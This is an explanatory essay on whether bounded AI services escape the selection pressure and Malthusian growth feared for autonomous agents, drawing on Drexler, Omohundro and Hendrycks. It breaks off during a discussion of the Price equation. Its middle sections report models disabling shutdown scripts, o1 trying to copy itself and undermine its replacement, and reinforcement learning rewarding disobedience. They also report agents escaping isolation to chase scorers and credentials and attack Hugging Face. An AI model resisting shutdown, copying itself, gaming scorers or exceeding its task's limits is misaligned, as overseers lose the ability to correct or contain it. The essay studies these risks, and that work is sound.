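# Do bounded AI services escape the selection pressure that acts on autonomous agents?

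## What is being claimed about AI services and replicators?

An artificial intelligence (AI) service is an AI system that performs tasks for a user on request and that other parties build, copy and withdraw. Machine translation and speech transcription are examples. Such services mostly carry out bounded tasks, which have a set output and set limits on time, resources and authority. An autonomous agent, by contrast, keeps pursuing a goal over time and chooses its own next steps.

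The difference matters to a debate about what would happen to the wealth that advanced AI might create. One worry is that anything able to copy itself will multiply until it has used up that wealth, much as a herd grows to the limit of its pasture. One reply is that services built for bounded tasks have no drive to reproduce and so cannot cause this growth. The main objection is that the growth may not require such a drive, because competition still selects among the products, software agents and firms that people build around AI services, and over time the variants that spread best will make up most of what exists.

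### Services and agents

The services view of AI owes most to K. Eric Drexler. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) objected to picturing advanced AI as a single powerful mind with aims of its own. He argued that this picture came from idealised models of human decision-makers. He preferred to start from the research and development that produces AI systems and the tasks they perform. He defined services as "tasks performed to serve a client", where the client could be a person or another program.

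Drexler expected the range of AI services to grow until it covered nearly everything people might want done, including developing new services. He called the result comprehensive AI services. Together, the services would amount to general intelligence because some combination of them could handle almost any task, but no single system would have to be a general-purpose agent.

His standard example is translation. A translation system takes in one string of text and puts out another. It would translate better if it knew more about history, chemistry and human motives, and it could in principle know more about all of these than any person does, but its task would still end with the translated text. *Book Review*, a discussion of the report on the blog Slate Star Codex, makes the same point about a future Google Translate that can handle puns across several languages but is still a translation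 app. In 2019 such a system was usually a separate program that engineers had trained to translate. Today a business may well get its translations from a large general model that also writes code and answers legal questions. The definition still applies, because it limits the task, not what the system knows.

The difference between a bounded service and an autonomous agent is easiest to see when both do the same job. The owner of a pottery shop in Portugal who wants German customers can paste the description of a bowl into a translation service and get the German text a second later. The service uses a little computing time, has no authority to do anything except return text, and does nothing more until somebody sends another request.

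Suppose the owner instead gives an autonomous agent a login to the shop's website, a payment card and a standing instruction to raise sales in Germany. Unlike translating the description of the bowl, this task has no set end. The agent decides which pages to translate first, checks which ones lead to sales, rewrites those that don't, buys advertisements, and uses what it has learned in the next month. It may send the description of the bowl to the same translation service. Developers commonly make such an agent by putting a model inside an agent wrapper, which is software that calls the model repeatedly and adds a goal, memory, tools and a budget.

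Drexler counts some agents as bounded services. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a London talk that shares its title with his later report, Drexler (2018) was inclined to call a system an agent if it is best thought of as directed toward goals, does some planning and interacts with the world. A self-driving car meets these criteria, but it also provides a service, and its trip ends when the passenger gets out. "Many services are agent-services", he said, and he expected them to pursue bounded goals in bounded time with bounded resources. The Malthusian worry concerns systems whose goals have no natural stopping point, like the goal of the shop's sales agent.

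Drexler's services model separates providing a service from developing it. A translation system need not be able to make translation systems. A separate process can collect data from many running copies, then train, test and release a new version, and new instances appear when somebody downloads the files. The service does not copy or improve itself, so it lacks what this debate calls reproductive autonomy, which is control over its own copying without a person's decision.

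### The Malthusian dynamic

The worry about wealth follows an argument Thomas Robert Malthus made in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798). *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), a post on a history blog, gives a simplified version: if resources grow linearly and population grows exponentially, population will fairly soon approach the limit of resources, and the resulting poverty will check its growth.

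A population that doubles each generation soon outgrows a harvest that rises by a fixed amount. Suppose an island has 250 people and a harvest of 1,000 rations, or four per person, and that each generation the population doubles while the harvest grows by 100 rations. After one generation, 500 people share 1,100 rations, or 2.2 each. After two, 1,000 people share 1,200 rations, or 1.2 each. A third doubling would leave 2,000 people with 1,300 rations. If each person needs one ration to live, the population cannot reach 2,000 in that generation, and from then on it can grow only as fast as the harvest.

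The same reasoning applies to software that earns money. Suppose customers will pay a total of $1 million a month for some kind of work, and each running copy of the program costs $2 a month in computing. With 100,000 copies, each earns $10, leaving a surplus of $8. If the whole surplus goes into running more copies, their number rises and each one earns less. Growth stops at 500,000 copies, when each earns only the $2 it costs to run and the entire $1 million goes to computing. If customers then double their spending, the number of copies eventually doubles to a million, and again there is no surplus. This is the Malthusian dynamic, in which numbers grow until average income falls to the cost of staying in existence.

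The result assumes that the surplus goes into more copies. The owner of the program could instead stop at 100,000 copies and spend $800,000 a month on something else, or a competitor could cut prices and pass the money to customers. Humans have not reliably behaved as the simple model requires either. Over the past two centuries, output in many countries grew much faster than Malthus had allowed, and families had fewer children as they became richer. So anyone worried about AI needs to explain what would keep turning income into more copies. Evolution has supplied such a mechanism in organisms, and the reply and the objection disagree about whether anything would supply one for AI services.

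### Selection and replicators

In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin stated the conditions for natural selection without mentioning genes or even living things. Members of a population must differ in some trait (variation), offspring must resemble their parents in that trait more than they resemble the rest of the population (heredity), and the trait must affect how many offspring an individual leaves (differential fitness). The make-up of the population changes over generations by natural selection only when all three conditions hold. For example, heredity is missing when a translation product doubles its sales because a celebrity happened to mention it, since the next version inherits nothing that would make this happen again.

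Lewontin's conditions for natural selection are variation, heredity and differences in fitness, none of which requires a desire to reproduce. Software can vary, and it can be copied more faithfully than any organism. Drexler himself observed that AI systems, like other software, can best avoid being scrapped by providing valuable services without disrupting their own operation. He also observed that they typically acquire resources by offering something of value, though he listed theft and fraud as other routes. He is describing differences in fitness that depend mostly on usefulness to customers.

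Selection pressure is the tendency of some variants to spread or persist more than others because of their features. Replicator pressure is the narrower case in which selection favours whatever gets itself copied most, regardless of what else it does. The two favour the same variants as long as good work is the surest way to get copied, but they favour different ones when some other feature, such as being hard to cancel, leads to more copies than good work does.

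A replicator is anything that people or natural processes copy and whose features affect how often they copy it, whether or not it wants to be copied. The biologist Richard Dawkins, who popularized the word in the 1970s, distinguished replicators from the vehicles that carry them. In his account, genes are the replicators and an animal's body is a vehicle. The body gathers food, escapes predators and dies, while the genes pass down the generations.

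With AI, the separation between what gets copied and what carries it is wider, and several things could fill each role. People copy the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, the written instructions that turn the model into a legal assistant, and the business plan of the firm that sells it. The carriers include the running program, the data centre and the firm. A change that benefits a carrier can reduce the number of copies of what it carries. For example, a firm can replace one model with a rival's over a weekend and do better as a result, while the model it dropped loses thousands of running copies. Anyone who claims that competition selects for some trait in AI therefore needs to specify what gets copied and what carries it.

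The replicator equation describes how fast selection acts. Let x_i be the share of the population that belongs to variant i, let f_i be the growth rate of that variant, and let f_avg be the average growth rate over all variants, weighted by their shares. Then

dx_i/dt = x_i(f_i − f_avg).

The equation follows from simple growth. If the number of copies of each variant grows at its own rate f_i, the total grows at the average rate f_avg, and each variant's share of the total grows at the rate f_i − f_avg. A variant therefore gains share when it grows faster than average, and a variant that grows more slowly loses share even if it does well by every other standard.

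For a worked case, take two versions of a service in monthly steps. The new version has 1% of the market and grows by 10% a month. The old version has the other 99% and grows by 5%. In the first month the average growth rate is 0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 5%, or 5.05%, so the share of the new version moves from 1% to 0.01 × 1.10/1.0505, about 1.05%. It is quicker to follow the ratio between the two versions. It starts at 1 to 99 and rises each month by a factor of 1.10/1.05, or about 1.048. The new version reaches half the market when the ratio is 1 to 1, which takes ln 99 / ln(1.10/1.05) = 98.8 months, so about 99 in whole months. (With growth that compounds continuously at the same two rates, the equation gives about 92 months.)

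The new version gains market share slowly at first, reaching 1.7% after a year and about 9% after 50 months, but by month 150 it has 92%. A difference in growth that few customers would notice is enough for the new version to replace the leading product if the difference lasts more than eight years.

The proviso is hard for software to meet. Drexler (2025) points out in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, which he has since retitled *The Resource Frame*, that when one team develops a useful innovation, others can adopt it immediately and combine it with their own, whereas a bat cannot acquire a bird's wing. If the makers of the old version copy whatever made the new one popular, the gap in growth rates closes long before month 99. The feature has then spread through the whole market but the product that introduced it has not, so the feature is the replicator to watch.

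The equation also does not determine whether the market grows. In the example both versions are growing, and by month 99 the old one has about 125 times as many users as it began with, even though its share has fallen by half. The shares would follow the same path in a market of fixed size, as long as the ratio of 1.10 to 1.05 held. Selection can therefore continue for years without any Malthusian growth. Malthusian growth can also happen without selection. A million identical copies could multiply until each earned only its running costs, with no variation among them for selection to act on. An argument that infers Malthusian growth from competition therefore needs a premise connecting the two.

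### The reply and the objection

Drexler argues that AI systems do not by default acquire the drives of organisms, because developers select them for doing tasks well, not for surviving. His essay does not discuss Malthusian growth. The reply uses his claim as one premise (R3 below) and adds the others.

- R1. A Malthusian dynamic requires something that keeps turning surplus income into more copies until the surplus is gone.
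- R2. In living things, an evolved drive to survive and reproduce does this.
- R3. AI services built for bounded tasks have no such drive.
- R4. People decide how many copies of a service to run, and they stop when a further copy is not worth its cost to them.
- R5. Therefore a population of bounded AI services will not grow until it has used up the new wealth.

Drexler is more cautious than this argument. In the 2019 report, he asks how evolutionary pressures could produce "perverse strategic behavior" in systems that are nominally not agents, and he leaves the question for further study. He also says that there is no sharp line between agents and non-agents, and he singles out money-maximizers, adaptive agents that people might build to pursue profit without limit, as a particularly difficult problem. In a note to the 2025 essay, he lists several ways AI systems might come to preserve themselves,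 including economic pressure on "AI/corporate entities", about which he writes "beware!". In another essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he grants that systems which persistently pursue unbounded goals would favour acquiring resources and preserving themselves. R3 is thus a claim about what happens by default with bounded tasks, and it allows for exceptions that people or markets might create.

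The objection starts from those exceptions. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that competition among AI developers is enough to set natural selection going. Applied to bounded services and taken as far as Malthusian growth, the argument needs these steps:

- O1. Selection requires variation, heredity and differential fitness, and it does not require a drive to reproduce.
- O2. AI services, the software agents that developers build from them and the firms that sell them meet all three conditions.
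- O3. Competition among them is strong enough, and lasts long enough, for the differences to add up.
- O4. The variants that win include some that gather resources, resist withdrawal or gain control over their own copying, and not only those that serve customers best.
- O5. These variants, or the firms that run them, put their surplus into further expansion until income falls to cost.
- O6. Therefore keeping individual services bounded does not prevent a Malthusian dynamic.

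Much of this is compatible with the reply. A person could accept R3 together with O1, O2 and O3, and conclude that markets will select strongly among services that have no drives, as they have long done among brands of soap. The disagreement begins at O4. If selection favors only usefulness to paying customers, then the winning services are useful, R4 stands, and customers keep much of the gain. If it also favors services that are good at staying switched on or controlling a budget, then over many rounds it could produce something that has the effects R2 attributes to a drive.

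O5, the joining premise, can fail even where O4 is true, since a service that is very hard to cancel might keep its place in the market for decades without ever adding a copy. O5 can also hold where O4 is false, since firms might spend the whole surplus on outdoing one another while every AI system they run remains a tool with no influence over that spending. So evidence about the motives of AI systems, however good, could settle R3 and still leave O5 open.

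## Why might a bounded AI service have no drive to reproduce?

The premise that services built for bounded tasks have no drive to reproduce (R3) is a claim about how developers make AI systems. Drexler argues for it most fully in *The Resource Frame*, which he revised substantially in January 2026. People who think in what he calls the creature frame expect advanced AI to behave like an animal, with its own goals and an interest in staying alive. In the resource frame, intelligence is instead a pool of capabilities that people can shape, combine and direct.

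Drexler traces the tendency to picture AI systems as creatures to people's experience of animals and one another, all products of biological evolution. Every ancestor of a living fox, going back billions of years, survived long enough to reproduce and pass on its DNA. The fox's hearing and caution exist because they helped its ancestors reproduce, or because they came along with traits that did. He argues that AI systems have a different history, because their developers select for other things.

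### What training selects

Drexler looks at selection in four places: a model's parameters, its architecture, the procedure for training it and the data.

The parameters are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Training changes them in small steps to reduce the loss, which measures how badly the model does on its training task. In gradient descent, the standard method, each step is

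θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old),

where θ stands for all the parameters, L is the loss, ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step.

When a language model learns to predict text, its loss on each word is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. If updates raise that probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the loss falls from 1.61 to 0.69. The loss depends only on the prediction and the text, so this kind of training cannot favour parameters for lasting longer or having more copies.

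Gradient descent also uses failures in a way that evolution does not. A half-trained translation model that confuses a river bank with a bank that lends money is useless as a product, but the next update starts from its parameters and keeps whatever they got right.

In the other three places, people select more directly. Researchers keep architectures that learn efficiently and perform well, keep training procedures that reliably produce useful systems, and choose data that lead to the behaviour they want. A successful architecture may spread to thousands of projects because researchers choose it, and the models that use it need no tendency to make it spread.

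Drexler also doubts that there is always a definite individual to preserve. A customer-service product might use one model to search the company's records and another to draft the reply, and start both only when a question arrives. If the company replaces the drafting model with a cheaper one, it is hard to say whether the original system has survived.

He then lists features that organisms cannot do without and that developers can leave out of an AI system.

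| Feature | In organisms | In AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Species persist through it | People or other software can build and copy the system |
| Self-modification | Growth, healing and learning require it | Developers can update the system from outside |
| Continuity | Death ends an organism's contribution | A system can start when somebody needs it and stop afterwards |
| Action in the world | An organism must act to survive | A system can persist without acting, and respond without initiating |
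| Goal-directedness | It organises all of an organism's abilities | It is a range of learned patterns |

A system can work without these features, though developers may still have reasons to add some. Drexler expects more complex work to reward systems that remember earlier jobs and build up skills, but he describes what continues from job to job as knowledge. A delivery company could pool the experience of all its robots, send every robot the same updated parameters, and then scrap any one of them without losing what it had learned. Drexler even says that a self with a drive to preserve itself is not useful for performing tasks. If he is right, developers competing to sell better services have no commercial reason to build one.

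### Foundational and contingent agency

Drexler accepts that AI systems can pursue goals and that some may try to preserve themselves, but he distinguishes foundational drives from contingent agency. A foundational drive would be inherent in the system and organise everything it does, as the drives to survive and reproduce do in animals. Contingent agency arises from particular conditions and design choices, which developers or regulators could change.

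In the note where he warns about "AI/corporate entities", Drexler also names other routes to contingent agency. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. Another is an architecture that maintains a goal over time. A third is mimicry. Language models learn from text written by people who value their lives and seek power, and a model that can continue a novel about a prison break has learned something about escaping. Drexler thinks that such patterns depend on context and that developers can modify them more easily than they could remove a foundational drive.

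He regards profit maximisation by AI or corporate entities as worse than these, and it is highly relevant to the Malthusian worry. Suppose a firm uses one bounded service to set prices and another to buy computing capacity, and keeps whichever combination of services earns the most. Neither service has any drive to expand, but the firm may expand for as long as expansion is profitable.

*Agenty AGI How Tempting* (2022) makes a similar point using the example of an investor. Someone with stakes in many companies tends to reward those that maximise the discounted value of future profits, without trying very hard to predict how much they will spend on research and development. According to the post, this clearly violates the constraints Drexler wants on AI services. Each service may have a budget even though nobody limits their total budget.

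Drexler argues that foundational survival drives do not emerge by default from current machine learning. He states that he is not denying the serious risks of AI development or claiming that capable systems are automatically safe.

This makes the claim hard to refute by example. If a model resists being switched off, someone defending the claim can attribute the resistance to its instructions, its reward or novels in its training data. Stronger counter-evidence would be a model that protected itself across many unrelated tasks, though it was never instructed to do so or rewarded for it in training.

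### Does almost any goal lead to self-preservation?

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that systems can acquire such drives without an evolutionary history. He called them drives because sufficiently advanced systems will have them unless designers explicitly counteract them. His example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. It has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it would then play no more chess, and a reason to acquire more computing power, because that would help it play better.

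Omohundro (2016) extends the argument to reproduction in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*. If the robot can play more chess by copying itself, it should try to do so. He says the same logic applies to almost any simple goal, and to companies and bacteria as well as machines. He allows exceptions, such as the goal of turning oneself off, but does not think they matter for most real systems. Philosophers and AI researchers call the general idea instrumental convergence, meaning that systems with very different final goals would find many of the same means useful.

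Drexler replies that the argument applies only to systems that act on final goals, and that being able to reason about a goal is not enough. Omohundro had included this condition in a 2008 talk, where he defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*). A translation model that can explain how a bank robber might escape is intelligent in the ordinary sense, but it may not meet that definition.

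Whether a system has a drive to reproduce also depends on the period its goal covers. Suppose a chess program wins 90% of its games and plays 1,000 a year. If its goal is to win as many games as possible, nine extra copies would help by raising the yearly total from 900 wins to 9,000. If its goal is only to win the current game, copies would not help, because its chance of winning that game stays at 90% however many other games they play. Drexler says that training a system to win a game does not give it a drive to play often, or at all.

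The second program still has some of Omohundro's incentives. If being switched off counts as a loss, it has a reason to stay on until the game ends. It also has a reason to acquire more computing power or make copies of itself to help search for moves, since either could raise q from 0.90 to 0.92. But these reasons end with the game. A bounded goal can therefore give a system a temporary reason to protect or copy itself, but the Malthusian worry applies only if something keeps adding copies.

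*The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018) extends the reply by arguing that a program's goal has no meaning outside the set of options its designers let it search. A conventional chess program searches through moves on a board, and stealing a computer is not one of them. The argument works for chess programs but is much weaker for the pottery shop's sales agent, whose options include anything it can do with a website login and a payment card.

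Researchers have since tested systems with wider options. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews experiments by several organisations. In one, Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 rewrote or disabled the script in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 with one. Claude and Gemini models complied almost every time under the same conditions. After Palisade strengthened the instruction, resistance generally fell, but xAI's Grok 4 still interfered about 90% of the time.

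Apollo Research tested something closer to reproduction. It gave OpenAI's o1 a strongly worded goal and let it find messages about its coming replacement. In about 2% of tests, o1 tried to copy itself and interfere with the replacement model. Chin reads all this as a side effect of pursuing goals with tools and knowledge of the situation, and sees no evidence of a survival drive like an animal's. The wide differences between developers' models also suggest that training choices matter, as one would expect from Drexler's account.

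One of Palisade's findings fits this reading less well. Models resisted shutdown more when the researchers told them they would never run again. If they resisted only because they wanted to finish the maths problems, this should have made no difference, since any shutdown would interrupt the maths. Drexler's mimicry route could explain the increase, because human writing is full of characters who fear death more than an interruption. The wording may also have drawn the models' attention to the script. Neither explanation requires a foundational drive, but both involve something besides the task.

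### Motives that bring about their own selection

Another objection is that developers may select for a system's persistence without intending to. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed a behavioural selection model in which training and deployment can favour a motive that is not in anyone's training objective, provided it produces behaviour that leads developers or training algorithms to keep it.

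Reinforcement learning can teach a model to resist interruption even when its developers only wanted finished code. Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 for finishing a coding task and nothing otherwise, and a supervisor orders it to stop in 20% of attempts. If the model always finishes when left alone, obeying the orders earns an average of 0.8 per attempt. Ignoring them and finishing anyway earns 1, so training strengthens the disobedience.

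Developers can remove the advantage of ignoring an instruction to stop by giving a reward of 1 for obeying it, or reverse the advantage by penalising disobedience. The result is contingent in Drexler's sense, but developers must notice the problem before they can fix it. Chin reports that Palisade's researchers suspected a similar cause for the resistance they observed, since training on maths and coding often rewards little besides the right final answer.

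A motive that leads to the right behaviour is harder to correct. Three models could all do well in training even if one aims to help users, another aims for high scores, and the third aims to get itself deployed. If they give the same answers, a reward based on those answers will be the same for all three. The third model comes close to having the drive that R3 rules out, because it aims for its own continued use. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) reports that in a purpose-built test model, reinforcement learning amplified a tendency to act differently under supervision, although the reward did not target that tendency.

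In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry rejects the comparison between AI and living things. He says that genes have interests in a loose sense because their future numbers are at stake. A moth with deceptive markings on its wings understands nothing about deception, but the genes for those markings become more common if the markings fool predators. Boudry argues that a deployed language model has no such stake, because its future propagation doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone.

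This is too strong as a generalisation. If a model persuades users that poor work is good, they may keep paying for the model, and its developer may use their favourable ratings to train the next version. Future copies then depend partly on whether the deception succeeds, even though the current model learns nothing from it. Boudry concedes that natural selection in the wild could eventually create systems with a survival instinct, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. On the behavioural selection model, a slower process might occur during ordinary product development.

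A defender of Drexler can answer that a model that just does the work is as likely to be kept as one with a motive to be selected. That motive gives an advantage only where a model can appear to do well without doing well, for example when code that does not work passes a test. Better tests and more careful inspection by developers would make such cases rarer. R3 is therefore most secure for tasks whose results people can check easily and thoroughly.

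### Tenacity

In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that usefulness itself will push AI systems toward having drives. They think an AI might be able to cure Alzheimer's disease without a strong tendency to persist when it meets obstacles, since the disease might be curable with some simple drug discoveries, but they doubt the same is true of ageing. They expect AIs to become more driven as companies train them to solve harder problems.

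The argument is plausible as far as it concerns persistence within a task. A customer who wants a difficult program to work has good reason to buy the agent that keeps trying after its tenth error. Chin agrees that an agent that gives up at the first setback is useless for a long project, but warns that too much persistence makes an agent treat human correction as another obstacle.

An agent that persists at a task does not necessarily want to survive or reproduce. It may try 500 ways to fix a program and then stop once it works. Drexler wants to limit the authority and resources of AI systems that carry out tasks, while letting them be as capable as possible. Persistence is compatible with this design, though it makes the limits harder to maintain.

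The supplement's own comparison with human evolution also supports Drexler on reproduction. If Anyone Builds It points out that evolution gave people desires for things like hot meals and sharper axes. These desires helped people leave descendants but were not desires for descendants, and people eventually invented birth control. By analogy, training AIs for hard tasks might give them strong and unexpected desires, but there is no particular reason to expect a desire for more copies. Such AIs might be dangerous for other reasons, and they might still make copies as a means to something else.

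### The Hugging Face incident as evidence about motives

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test. Each had to exploit a piece of software through one specified weakness, and many of the tasks were impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning.

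To find out why agents joined the attack, METR used other AI systems to label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. An agent could receive several labels. In 97 cases the reasoning showed interest in the scorer, the program that would mark the agent's work, or in direct access to it. In 89 cases it showed interest in solutions or in records of other attempts, and in 66 it mentioned shared infrastructure or credentials. Helping other agents came up in 21 cases, and none of the labels concerned survival.

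Some agents that had little budget left, or thought they had already spoiled their chances, carried out experiments that could end their own runs but would give the other agents information about the scorer. One agent hesitated because it still had a very large budget and would lose its chance at the task if its run ended early, but it agreed after others urged it to go ahead. Another cancelled an experiment because the risk to its own task outweighed the likely benefit. In its reasoning, each agent treated its run as valuable for what it could still achieve.

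Before its budget ran out, the agent that had started the main message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and the project continued without the first agent. This resembles Drexler's account, in which knowledge can outlast any particular system, although he had in mind arrangements that people choose.

The incident is therefore much better evidence of agents overstepping limits to complete a task than of agents trying to stay alive. It also supports part of Omohundro's argument, since many agents sought infrastructure and credentials that nobody had given them. OpenAI called the main model in the attack a "highly-persistent internal model", as one would expect from the tenacity argument.

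The agents' motives are uncertain, because METR did not have time to check the labels in detail and an agent's written reasoning may not reveal everything that influences it. The setting was also a poor test of self-preservation, because the agents had finite budgets and nobody offered to keep them running in exchange for something. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain some of the sacrifices. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* that METR wants companies to investigate how training and deployment give rise to the motives behind such incidents.

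The more troubling result for bounded services may be that the agents did not need a survival drive to break their bounds. They had a specific task and instructions that specified which weakness to use. They often recognised that the attack was outside the task's scope and went ahead anyway, so the limit in their instructions did not restrict what they could do.

### Possible designs and prevailing designs

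Drexler believes that the burden of proof favours his side. In *The Resource Frame*, he says that people who argue from the creature frame must show that dangerous autonomous agency emerges in all sufficiently capable AI, while he needs to show only that some capable designs remain bounded and steerable.

A single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that capable AI must be dangerous, but few of the arguments above cover every case. Omohundro wrote about almost any goal and named exceptions, and Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a major disease might be curable without much tenacity. *Investigating the Role of Agency in AI X-Risk* says that on Drexler's model advanced AI need not seek power by default, but adds that there may be pressures toward seeking it.

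The dispute over Malthusian growth also concerns a whole population of systems. The reply holds only if bounded designs remain dominant or people contain the others, whereas the objection holds if some unbounded designs spread. Suppose 20 developers each have an independent 5% chance of releasing an agent that keeps expanding its operations. The probability that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, even though each developer will probably stay with a bounded design. Such an agent might not succeed, so the next question is what buyers would choose.

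Liability rules can determine whether buyers choose a bounded or an unbounded agent. Suppose a bounded agent stops for approval and finishes 80 jobs a day, while an unbounded one finishes 100. If each job is worth $100 and running costs are equal, the bounded agent produces $8,000 a day and the unbounded one $10,000. But if each job by the unbounded agent also has a 1% chance of causing $5,000 of damage, the expected damage is $5,000 a day, leaving a net value of $5,000. A buyer who has to pay for the damage will choose the bounded agent. If the damage falls on strangers who cannot recover the cost, the same buyer will choose the unbounded one.

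In his 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler wrote that adherence to the AI-services model "seems desirable, natural, and practical". If bounded services are the practical choice, competition may favour them. His view that a drive for self-preservation is useless for performing tasks supports this, since customers would have no reason to pay for one.

Customers have reasons to pay for agency, though. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, observe that it can give AI systems and their users capacities that passive systems lack. A company that wants software to run its warehouse overnight may get little from a service that waits for the next request. It could instead buy a tenacious agent with a firm spending limit and a fixed finishing time, which would still be a bounded service. But the availability of such an agent doesn't settle whether the company will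 keep those limits once a competitor drops them, which depends on the market.

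## Can something be selected without wanting to reproduce?

Wild wheat scatters its grain when the ears ripen. Early farmers brought home more grain from plants whose ears happened to stay in one piece, and they sowed some of that grain the next year. After many generations, most of the wheat in their fields held its grain until harvest, a trait that would seriously handicap a wild plant. The wheat did not want farmers to sow it, and the genes responsible for the trait spread even though they are stretches of DNA and cannot want anything.

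Navel oranges have no seeds, so the tree cannot reproduce in the usual way. But people like seedless fruit, so growers make new trees by grafting cuttings onto other rootstocks, and there are millions of navel orange trees today.

Simple computer viruses have no desires either. In the early 1990s, many spread on floppy disks that people left in a computer when they switched it on. As people gave up floppy disks and began to email documents, viruses hidden in documents overtook the older kind. Programmers supplied the new varieties, and people's habits determined which ones spread. But a virus contains instructions for copying itself, so it has the reproductive autonomy that the orange tree lacks. A program can therefore control its own copying without any drive to reproduce.

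Drexler himself made the general point long before he wrote about the resource frame. In *Comparative Ecology* (1988), he and the computer scientist Mark Miller argue that profitable businesses, politicians who win votes and government agencies that grow will come to dominate their fields. They write that evolution selects for those that act in accord with the motives of profit, votes and growth "whether or not they feel these motives". Suppose a government cuts the budget of any agency that achieves its goals cheaply. After a few rounds, the biggest agencies will be the ones that found reasons to spend, even if everyone who runs them cares only about the public.

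EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, is an example from software. It contained rules of thumb that competed for computing time. Each rule had a score for how interesting it was, and some rules scored others. One rule reached the highest possible score by listing itself as a creator of whatever the program judged interesting. It succeeded without wanting anything, because the program rewarded rules for their creations and did not check which rule had created what. Lenat dealt with such problems partly by putting some of the scoring rules where the program could not change them.

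Miller and Drexler thus accept the first step of the objection (O1). Accepting it is compatible with Drexler's later claim that AI systems have no survival drive by default. The dispute is about how much follows from O1.

### From competition to selfishness

The best-known attempt to draw a large conclusion is *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), which argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour.

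- H1. Firms and militaries compete, and those that hand more decisions to AI agents tend to beat those that hold back.
- H2. They will use many different agents, with different goals and limits (variation).
- H3. New agents will resemble earlier ones (retention).
- H4. Some agents will spread more than others because of their features (differential fitness).
- H5. Competition will weaken the safety measures that might otherwise determine which agents spread.
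- H6. Natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour.
- H7. Therefore the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

The claims about variation, retention and fitness (H2 to H4) are Lewontin's conditions, and Hendrycks can defend them easily. He notes that "retention does not require reproduction". A company that trains a new model from scratch will still reuse the architecture, data and training methods that worked last time, so the new model resembles the old one even though nobody copied it.

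Hendrycks's evidence for H5 comes from the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that its engineers could inspect. Developers later moved to deep learning, which performs better but is much harder to understand. Hendrycks blames competition for the loss of transparency. The example supports H5 because it shows developers giving up some understanding of their systems for better performance, but it does not show them accepting systems that work against their users.

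The step from selection to selfishness (H6) needs the most scrutiny. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish when it increases the spread of an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, and he says that it requires no intention. He says it is often selfish behaviour when an AI automates a task and a person loses their job. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and also counts it as selfish when AIs help people build more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder for humans to interpret.

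On this definition, a bounded translation service that puts a translator out of work may well be selfish. But H7 is alarming because it suggests agents that deceive people, seek power and resist being switched off, and a translation service can take over a market without doing any of these things. The definition makes H6 easy to accept, since the variants that spread are bound to be those whose behaviour helps them spread. Reaching deception and power-seeking requires the further premise that these spread an AI more effectively than good work and good conduct do.

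Hendrycks does offer reasons for the further premise. First, an AI built so tightly into daily operations that switching it off would be a nuisance is more likely to still be running in five years than one that is easy to switch off. Second, an agent told only not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so Hendrycks expects the less constrained agent to do better in general.

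But extra options help only if they don't put off the buyer. A bank might refuse to buy an agent that breaks the law when it expects to get away with it, because the bank would pay the fines. In that case, an agent constrained to obey the law would be copied more. The advantage of being hard to remove also has limits, as one of Hendrycks's own examples illustrates. Microsoft stopped users from removing its browser, Internet Explorer, and some websites required it. People still switched to Google's Chrome, which was faster and more reliable, and Microsoft's newer browser, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Chrome. But Internet Explorer lasted from 1995 until 2022, so Microsoft's tactics may have kept it in use for several extra years.

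Hendrycks also thinks AIs would cooperate with people in return for benefits, but only while people have something to offer. People supply the computing for bounded services and decide on every new copy, so they have a great deal to offer as long as they keep that control. Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich raise the related objection that AI development so far looks more like breeding by humans than like natural selection.

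### The missing model

The economist Tyler Cowen could not see why Hendrycks found the argument so forceful. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, he complained that the argument had no formal model, although evolutionary biology and economics have many.

Hendrycks does appeal to some mathematics, the Price equation, which describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

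Δz_avg = Cov(w, z)/w_avg + E(w·Δz)/w_avg.

Here z is the trait, w is the number of copies each variant leaves, and Δz is the difference in z between the copies and the original. The covariance term measures selection and is positive when variants with more of the trait leave more copies. The other term covers changes during copying, so it is zero when the copies are exact.

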